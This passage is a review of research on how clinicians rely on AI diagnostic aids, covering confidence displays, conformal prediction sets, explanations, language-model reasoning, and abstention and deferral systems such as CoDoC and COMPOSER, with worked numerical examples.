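*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment on confidence scores with 72 laypeople recruited online. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

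People who saw these scores relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level. The scores improved trust calibration but didn't make final answers more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for people alone, and it was more accurate than they were at every confidence level, so they gained nothing by doubting its less confident answers. When its confidence was high, they already agreed with it in most cases and had few of their own answers to correct. The paper reports reliance by confidence level but not by whether the advice was right.

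By the reliance rule, doubting the AI when its confidence is low helps only if the clinician does better than the AI on those cases. Clinicians may well do better. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined the diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, from chest X-rays. Physicians were more accurate than the AI on X-rays where the AI had low confidence, and the AI was often more accurate where the physicians were unsure. The two could therefore complement each other, but this result doesn't show that physicians would use the AI's confidence well if they saw it.

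Direct evidence from clinicians is scarce. Jackson and colleagues, who included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, found two that tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. This result could reflect automation bias, and it is a reason the certainty score has to track the AI's errors. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help non-experts.

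Clinicians also need time to weigh a score against their own findings. Zhang and colleagues made participants wait ten seconds before they could submit a prediction, but a busy doctor may not pause that long. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had the AI, because they relied on it more. That reliance works well when the AI is right, but the finding suggests that clinicians in a hurry will rely more on the AI's answer than on any signal about when to doubt it.

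Some changes to a display raise or lower reliance without helping people tell when the AI is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedged wording made people accept fewer of the AI's answers but did not improve their accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's accuracy. Overstating confidence can help people who follow a good AI too rarely, but it would also make the AI's wrong answers more persuasive, so it is a poor choice for a hospital.

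### Sets of possible answers

The size of a conformal prediction set shows how uncertain the model is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a randomised trial with 450 laypeople. Participants identified an object in a briefly shown photograph, chose the emotion in an online comment or classified a name in a sentence. Some had no help and some saw the model's top three answers. The rest saw a conformal set, which contained the right answer about as often as the top three but could be shorter.

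People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with the top three answers in all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers every time. Most of the gain came from cases where the set held a single answer. When the researchers repeated the task with looser sets, which averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

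The model's first choice in the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better to accept it than to choose from the set. They could not do so reliably because the display showed neither the model's ranking nor its probabilities. The model alone also did better than people with sets in the name task. On objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people with no help. Displaying uncertainty is meant to prevent this kind of overreliance.

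Participants picked an answer from the conformal set about as often as the set contained the right one (95% compared with a stated 94% in the object task). Like any agreement rate, this is weak evidence of good calibration, because a person could reject 5% of sets and still accept most of the sets that lacked the right answer.

A prediction set can also omit information a doctor needs to make a decision. With a cut-off of 25%, a patient with a 45% chance of sepsis and a 40% chance of another infection gets the set "sepsis or another infection". A patient with chances of 70% and 26% gets the same set. If the doctor's threshold for treating sepsis lies between 45% and 70%, the two patients should receive different care. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that, in general, there is no fully defined best way to use a prediction set, whereas decision theory gives a clear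 rule for using a calibrated probability. Showing the probabilities beside the set would solve this problem but make the screen busier.

### Explanations of images

The best-known test of explanations with clinicians found that the explanations gave little protection against a biased model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised survey in JAMA, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model's prediction.

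Clinicians alone were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A model built to be systematically wrong about some patients, for example because of their age, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Given the study's margin of error, explanations might have recovered as much as 7 points, but even that would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

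Jackson and colleagues count this study among six in which explanations made no difference to clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five others and worsened it in two. The count is a rough guide, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. More worryingly, in three studies explanations made clinicians do worse when the AI was wrong, because the explanations made its advice more convincing.

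When explanations help, most of the gain usually comes from the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

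Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), found a similar average result but very different individual responses. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of training images that resembled parts of the scan, much as a sonographer might compare a fetus to others they have seen at 30 weeks. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not significant.

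One participant agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, but with only ten participants they could have detected only a very strong link.

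The model's average error was 9.4 days, so these participants would have done better on average by always copying it. Nicolson and colleagues classed each response by whether the participant had relied on the model when its estimate was better than theirs. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so they might behave differently on a task they have trained for.

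### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model can explain its reasoning in words, which a clinician may find easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had each radiologist diagnose 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three received GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

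Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis in 30% of readings with the reasoning, compared with 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. These results give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors.

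Part of the advantage of written-out reasoning over a plain diagnosis came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. If every radiologist went from wrong to right on that one case, the change would account for 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

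In the seven cases where the ranked list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of readings, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those cases. This overreliance is surprising because doctors often list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. These radiologists seem to have treated the AI's ranking as a recommendation. Unlike a conformal set, the list always had five entries, so its length did not indicate uncertainty.

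Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the best kind of help depended on the task. Their participants solved puzzles with no medical content, so the results are weaker evidence about clinicians. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with AI advice that was right on six out of ten questions. In the table, "corrected" means that a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

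| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations improved responses to both right and wrong advice, which is rare in this field, but people still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The paper gives identical test statistics for correction and accuracy, so one may be a copying error, but the gap in accuracy is large.

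The pattern was different for visual puzzles, which 100 other people solved. With the AI's written explanations, people followed 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. With probabilities, they followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences were not significant, and the two groups received advice from different AI systems, whose errors may not have been equally easy to spot. The contrast may arise because people can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. If so, an explanation that cites a laboratory value should be more useful to a doctor than a fluent account of a shadow on an X-ray.

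*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should not show users a model's step-by-step reasoning as an explanation. The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and it resembles human deliberation closely enough to make the model seem like an authority. However, the paper contains no experiment, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did not accept more wrong diagnoses when they saw reasoning. A doctor can also use reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model works, provided the doctor treats it as an argument to check against the chart and not as a record of what the model did.

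### More confidence without more accuracy

Explanations seem to raise confidence more reliably than accuracy. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports the same effect in 16 nephrology and obstetrics clinicians, who became significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate, with an AI that showed the basis for its predictions. The participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study also became slightly more confident at each stage. Extra confidence without extra accuracy is harmful because a doctor who feels surer may be less inclined to order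 another test or ask a colleague.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on users' confidence. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that participants were equally confident whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or neither. However, they were less confident when the AI was unsure.

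### Cues instead of a recommendation

An AI can also supply information for the clinician's own reasoning. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive care physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis cases. Three of each physician's cases came with AI information, which varied by case and could be a risk score, a recommended treatment, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or how the patient was unusual.

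The list of unusual features is close to a warning that the patient is unfamiliar, but it also shows why. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, although a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked further into the patient's heart function and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who saw no AI information gave her more than a litre. The list of features typical of similar patients did not visibly influence anyone.

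Naming an option also affected treatment. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The study was small and did not measure whether these decisions were better, so it can show how a cue influences a physician's thinking but not whether it improves care. Physicians also differed on when to look at the AI's output. One wanted to assess the patient first and look at the unusual features only if treatment wasn't working, which would reduce the risk of adopting the AI's assessment too early.

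### Different displays for ambiguous and unfamiliar patients

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the display should depend on why the model is uncertain. The paper considers an AI that prescribes drugs on its own and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. If the case is ambiguous, the clinician would see a summary of the competing options. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, the clinician would see the clinical data with no recommendation, because the model has no sound basis for one and the clinician might follow it anyway.

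In a survey of 136 US prescribers, mostly from one university-associated hospital system, 71.0% preferred to see competing options for an ambiguous case. For an unfamiliar patient, 46.9% preferred no recommendation, but 36.9% still wanted to see the options. The survey used written scenarios and did not test whether these displays would lead to better prescriptions, so that benefit remains a hypothesis.

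Listing options for ambiguous patients but not for unfamiliar ones could mislead clinicians in two ways. First, the list can influence their choices. The radiologists who saw a ranked list often chose its first entry when it was wrong, and mentioning diuretics made intensive care physicians more likely to consider them. Second, the system could mistake an unfamiliar patient for an ambiguous one and list options that the model has no good reason to offer. A randomised study could compare this approach with showing a single percentage for every case. It could use ambiguous and unfamiliar patients whose correct treatment is known, and measure separately how often clinicians accept right advice and resist wrong advice.

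## Choosing which cases the model leaves to the clinician

A system can withhold a doubtful prediction, rather than show it with a warning, and leave the case to the clinician. Abstention rules select these cases based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, while deferral rules also account for whether the clinician would do better.

### When to withhold an output

Chow published the simplest abstention rule in 1970. Let e be the probability that the model is wrong about this patient, E the loss from a wrong answer, and A the loss from withholding the answer, such as the time a doctor needs to work up the case unaided. Showing the answer has an expected loss of e × E, and withholding it has a loss of A, so withholding is better when e exceeds A/E.

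If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should withhold every output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The AI in the reliance example is wrong on 3% of common cases and 38% of uncommon ones, so this rule would withhold its output on exactly the 200 uncommon cases. Decision2Care's cut-off of 0.70 works the same way. If its confidence were a calibrated probability, the cut-off would imply that an error is about 3.3 times as bad as an abstention.

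When a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm, the system should need stronger evidence to rule the disease out than to raise an alert. Suppose we score the harm of a missed case of sepsis as 9, a false alarm as 1 and an abstention as 0.3. If the probability of sepsis is p, answering "no sepsis" has an expected harm of 9p and answering "sepsis" has an expected harm of 1 − p. Both exceed 0.3 when p is between 3.3% and 70%, so abstaining is best in that range. The system can answer "sepsis" when p is 71%, but it should answer "no sepsis" only when p is below 3.3%.

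### When to pass a case on

Chow's rule penalizes every abstention equally, but a clinician will do well on some of the withheld cases and badly on others. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about an elderly man with several illnesses, and the clinician is 60% likely. For a young woman who has just had surgery, the figures are 90% for the model and 97% for the clinician. The model should handle the man's case and leave the woman's to the clinician, even though the model is much more likely to be right about her than about him.

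No abstention cut-off can produce that result, because any cut-off low enough to withhold the woman's prediction also withholds the man's. The table shows the number of correct decisions for 100 patients like each of them.

| Rule | Patients like the man | Patients like the woman | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never withhold | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Withhold above a 20% chance of error | 60 | 90 | 150 |
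| Withhold above a 5% chance of error | 60 | 97 | 157 |
| Pass on when the doctor is likelier to be right | 70 | 97 | 167 |

Let m be the model's chance of being right about a patient and c the clinician's. Passing the case to the clinician changes the chance of a correct decision by c − m, so it is worthwhile when c − m exceeds T, the value of the clinician's time as a fraction of the harm from an error. For the woman, c − m is 7 percentage points, so the model should pass her case on if T is 5% but keep it if T is 10%. When some errors do more harm than others, the rule uses expected harm instead of accuracy.

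The clinicians' average accuracy is a poor substitute for c because they may struggle with the same cases as the model. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes a retrospective Dutch study of more than 41,000 screening mammograms in which radiologists shared the reading with an AI. The study's lead author, Sarah Verboom, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was less certain about.

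### Learning the comparison from past decisions

Learning-to-defer methods use past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. For each case, they need the model's input data, the confirmed diagnosis and a decision a clinician made without AI.

Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train the model and the deferral rule together. The training loss includes the model's error on each case the system keeps, and the clinician's recorded error plus a penalty for using the clinician's time on each case it passes on. Training reduces the total loss, so the model can end up weaker on cases that clinicians handle well and stronger on the rest.

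In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag added "pass to the clinician" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for putting weight on the correct diagnosis and, when the recorded clinician was right, on passing the case on as well. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's weight becomes proportional to its chance of being right. For the elderly man, suppose the chances are 70% for sepsis, 30% for no sepsis and 60% that the clinician is right. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 44%, 19% and 38%, so the model answers "sepsis". For the young woman, chances of 90%, 10% and 97% become weights of 46%, 5% and 49%, so the model passes her case to the clinician.

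These methods can pass more cases to the clinician than they need to. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty. On chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, their method passed on 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the estimate. Both versions had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV) of 0.96.

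Breast screening is convenient for developing deferral rules because many programmes record each radiologist's opinion. A team developing them for sepsis would have to infer doctors' opinions from the orders those doctors placed before any alerts went live.

A rule also reflects the strengths of the clinicians in its training data. Suppose the 97% for patients like the young woman came from consultants, but at night a junior doctor sees them and is right 85% of the time. Passing these patients to the junior doctor lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of raising it by 7. If consultants see fewer than about 42% of these patients, the hospital would get more cases right by leaving them all to the model.

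Later systems have the same dependence. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at early scarring. A hospital whose radiologists rarely see cirrhosis couldn't assume the same division of work would suit it.

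### CoDoC

A hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't retrain it, so it has little use for methods that train the model and the rule together. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that needs only the product's scores. It works in four steps.

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision without AI and the confirmed outcome.
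2. Estimate how often clinicians were right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. Smooth the estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them.
3. Choose how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity, and use that weight to work out whether the clinicians or the AI did better at each score.
4. Pass on new cases with scores at which the clinicians did better, and use the AI's answer for the rest.

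For example, 1,000 mammograms might score just above the AI's cut-off, 20 of them from women with cancer. The AI would recall all the women for more tests. Radiologists would recall 17 of the women with cancer and 80 of the women without it. Leaving these mammograms to radiologists would therefore miss 3 more cancers but spare 900 women without cancer a recall, so the choice depends on the weight set in step 3.

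The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table includes the versions of CoDoC that favoured specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
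| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC passed cases to double reading, it matched or improved on normal practice in both sensitivity and specificity, with a third of the reads. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with one radiologist as more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was higher, but its sensitivity was lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

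CoDoC deferred to radiologists more often on mammograms from women over 70, although it had no information about age. The AI had much lower specificity than radiologists in this group, and CoDoC could evidently identify many of the doubtful cases from the AI's scores. CoDoC recovered much of the lost specificity but still did no better than the radiologists alone.

Deferral helped some AI products but not others. In a test on chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but brought no clear gain for the other two, which were the most accurate. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted them directly to the test data, which should make any rule look better than it is. Even then, there was almost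 nothing to gain. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with radiologists whose decisions it had not learned from. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every such radiologist in the English test data. But they all worked in the same screening programme, so this is weak evidence of how CoDoC would perform with a junior doctor or a radiologist in another country. The researchers also refitted the deferral rule with local cases at a US screening centre that was new to the AI, and as few as 40 cases were enough for CoDoC to do better than either the AI or the radiologists. Refitting seems a practical way to adapt a rule to new staff, although 40 cases could contain very few cancers, and a hospital should use more if it can.

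### Two thresholds in German breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler rule with two thresholds. The AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the AI fills in a normal report. The radiologist reads all the other mammograms without seeing the AI's assessment. If the radiologist calls a mammogram normal but its score is above the upper threshold, a warning appears, which the researchers call a safety net.

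They chose the thresholds on one set of mammograms and tested them on others, including 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without from two screening sites new to the AI. In their main set-up, the lower threshold was meant to catch 97% of cancers and the upper one to avoid warnings for 98% of healthy women. The table shows this set-up and two alternatives.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared without a radiologist |
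|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Thresholds of 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Thresholds of 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Thresholds of 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist on average, but the two combined were better than either alone because the AI decided only the cases where its score was very high or very low. The last two rows show that the choice of thresholds also affects which kind of improvement a programme gets. A programme short of radiologists might choose the set-up that clears 73.8% of mammograms, while one that wants to find more cancers could choose the last row and accept more false alarms.

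These sensitivities look higher than CoDoC's partly because the two studies counted cancers differently. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found, so a sensitivity of 100% means matching two radiologists and their consensus meeting. The data leave out cancers that both radiologists missed and that appeared before the next screening round, so the study can't show how many of these the AI would have caught or wrongly cleared. Vara, the company that develops the AI, funded the study.

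With few cancers in the data, many pairs of thresholds can look equally good, and a team may pick one that does worse on new patients. CoDoC's smoothing is meant to prevent this. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC and a direct search for thresholds gave nearly identical results with large data sets, but that CoDoC did better with a small one.

### The assumption behind the results

In both studies, when the rule left a mammogram to the radiologist, the researchers used the decision radiologists had made before any AI was involved. They therefore assumed that clinicians decide these cases as they would without AI. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists accept every normal report the AI fills in and every warning from the safety net.

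*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* similarly assumes independent decisions when it combines the separate answers of an AI and one emergency physician on chest X-rays. Flagging an X-ray when either found a problem gave 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Requiring both to find it raised specificity to 99.5% but cut sensitivity to 45%. The paper describes these results as simulations, and automation bias could change the physician's decisions in practice.

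Clinicians may well behave differently once the system is running, partly because the mix of cases they read changes. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. If the AI clears 630 of the 1,000 mammograms and misses 3% of the cancers, about 1.6% of the 370 left for radiologists show cancer, instead of 0.6%. Radiologists may recall women more readily if they notice this, or read less carefully if they trust the AI to catch mistakes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues have since studied a later version of the German system in live use, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025).

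### Indeterminate cases in COMPOSER

COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model whose introduction coincided with lower mortality, abstains when a patient is unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how. Every hour, the model condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers and compares it with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The researchers chose these examples partly because they had few missing values and the model had predicted them well.

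The comparison is a form of conformal prediction. For each set, COMPOSER calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If 30 of 1,000 septic examples are at least as unusual, the share is 3%, which is below the 5% limit, so the patient does not match the septic set. If the share for the non-septic set is 12%, the patient matches that set and still gets a sepsis score. COMPOSER labels the hour indeterminate and gives no score only when the patient matches neither set.

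In more than 6 million hourly predictions at two health systems, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of non-septic windows and 8% of septic ones indeterminate. Both rates were higher in intensive care, at 25% to 28% for non-septic windows and 12% to 14% for septic ones. In the typical cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients had every septic window labelled indeterminate and so went without any score.

The paper credits the indeterminate label with reducing false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models, but those models also differed from COMPOSER in other ways. The 85.5% fall in false alarms in intensive care at the second health system is also hard to reconcile with PPV, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. With similar sensitivity, such a large fall should have raised PPV much more.

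Shashikumar and colleagues admit it is not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. Their counts imply that roughly 1% of indeterminate windows were septic, compared with about 0.8% of windows with low scores, so on average the indeterminate label gives clinicians little reason for either alarm or reassurance. But it covers very different patients, such as someone with no recent blood tests and someone with complete results unlike other patients'. The researchers suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a nurse might see advice to order more tests. This would move COMPOSER closer to deferral, since its present rule ignores whether the clinician can do better.

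### COMPOSER-LLM

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's next system, COMPOSER-LLM, which passes uncertain cases to a language model before involving a clinician. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately, and a score below 0.5 triggers none. The language model reads the patient's notes to assess the cases in between, where alerts are often false.

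The language model searches the notes for about 50 signs, such as fever, confusion or a history of blood clots. It checks for each sign three times, and the system uses the majority answer. A separate calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pulmonary embolism. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

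The table gives results for emergency patients from October to December 2023. Results from a silent trial in May and June 2024 are in brackets.

| | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per 100 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% (70.8%) | 22.6% (25.1%) | 3.7 (3.4) |
| COMPOSER-LLM, checking only for sepsis | 72.1% (70.5%) | 31.9% (36.3%) | 2.1 (2.0) |
| COMPOSER-LLM, ranking all 19 conditions | 72.1% (70.8%) | 52.9% (58.2%) | 0.87 (0.86) |

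The gain came from combining the two models. When the researchers simply asked the language model whether an uncertain patient had sepsis, sensitivity was 34.4% and PPV 35.1%. The choice of language model seems to matter less. In Shashikumar and Nemati's *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, a model about a sixth the size did almost as well in the version that checks only for sepsis.

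The PPV of 52.9% is too high because the study used different criteria for true and false alerts. An alert counted as correct for a patient with sepsis if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but counted as false for a patient without sepsis only if sepsis was ranked first. A patient with heart failure whose list had sepsis in third place could therefore set off an alert that nurses would see but the study did not count as false. The reported sensitivity is also higher than it would be across the whole emergency department, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once.

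The width of the uncertain band sets the balance between false alarms and missed sepsis, as a cut-off does in Chow's rule. According to the *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM*, a band from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 82.5% and a PPV of 24.9%. Extending the band to 0.8 lowers sensitivity to 65.1% and raises PPV to 64.5%.

Two physicians on the research team reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. These patients may well benefit from a visit. But a high proportion is unsurprising, because for scores in the uncertain band the system sends an alert only if the language model has found such a suspicion in the notes. In one example from the supplement, the language model cited a suspected urinary tract infection. If a doctor has already written down the suspicion, the alert partly repeats the doctor's opinion,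 much as version 1 of Epic's model did when it used antibiotic orders. The language model also needs a note to read, which can delay the alert until someone has started one.

COMPOSER-LLM replaced COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (May 2026), a conference abstract, compares the following eight months with the 20 months before. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The fall remained significant after adjustment for season, patient numbers and other illnesses.

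This improvement is modest and probably real, but it doesn't show that clinicians became better at telling true alerts from false ones. A system that looks for suspected infection in the notes will send fewer alerts about patients in whom nobody suspects it. The number of alerts also rose from about 127 a month to 247. At the midpoint of each range, clinicians rejected about 35 alerts a month before the change and 49 after it, so the total burden of unconvincing alerts may have grown. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but the change was not significant. The main outcome was the response to alerts, which doesn't cover patients with sepsis whose alerts the language model suppressed.

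## Testing abstention and deferral with clinicians

An online experiment with 259 clinicians in the United States tested the assumption that clinicians decide cases where the AI withholds its output as they would without any AI. The assumption held fairly well for diagnostic accuracy but not for the kinds of errors clinicians made.

### Hiding predictions that are mostly wrong

The participants, mostly hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers had based the cases on 45 real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Participants rated how likely each condition was and chose treatments.

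Clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 of them saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except for 28 of the 135 predictions, where they saw a message that the model deferred to them. The researchers had picked those 28 because the model was mostly wrong on them. Its accuracy averaged 10% on those predictions and 91% on the other 107.

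The table shows how clinicians did on the 28 predictions. False positives are given as a share of the patients who did not have the condition or need the treatment, and misses as a share of those who did.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
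| Treatment: correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment: missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The study's abstract gives slightly higher figures for diagnostic accuracy (66%, 56% and 64%), but the pattern is the same. Hiding the predictions restored almost all of the lost accuracy in diagnosis and slightly less than half of it in treatment. Clinicians still missed more diagnoses and treatments than they had without AI, though only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

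The benefit of hiding the predictions depends on how harmful a missed treatment is compared with an unnecessary one. Suppose 100 patients need a treatment and 100 do not. At the rates in the table, clinicians make 71 errors without AI, 96 with the prediction shown and 83 with it hidden, so hiding it removes about half of the extra errors. But if a missed treatment does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary one, counting each missed treatment as nine errors gives totals of 319, 424 and 419, so hiding the prediction removes almost none of the extra harm.

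### Why clinicians may have missed more

The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. To try to prevent this, they had required clinicians in the deferral group to answer a question correctly at the start of the survey, showing they understood that a deferral was not an opinion either way. But clinicians could still have forgotten this several cases later.

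The other explanation they offer is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a score of 90 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, a doctor may settle on heart failure and stop looking.

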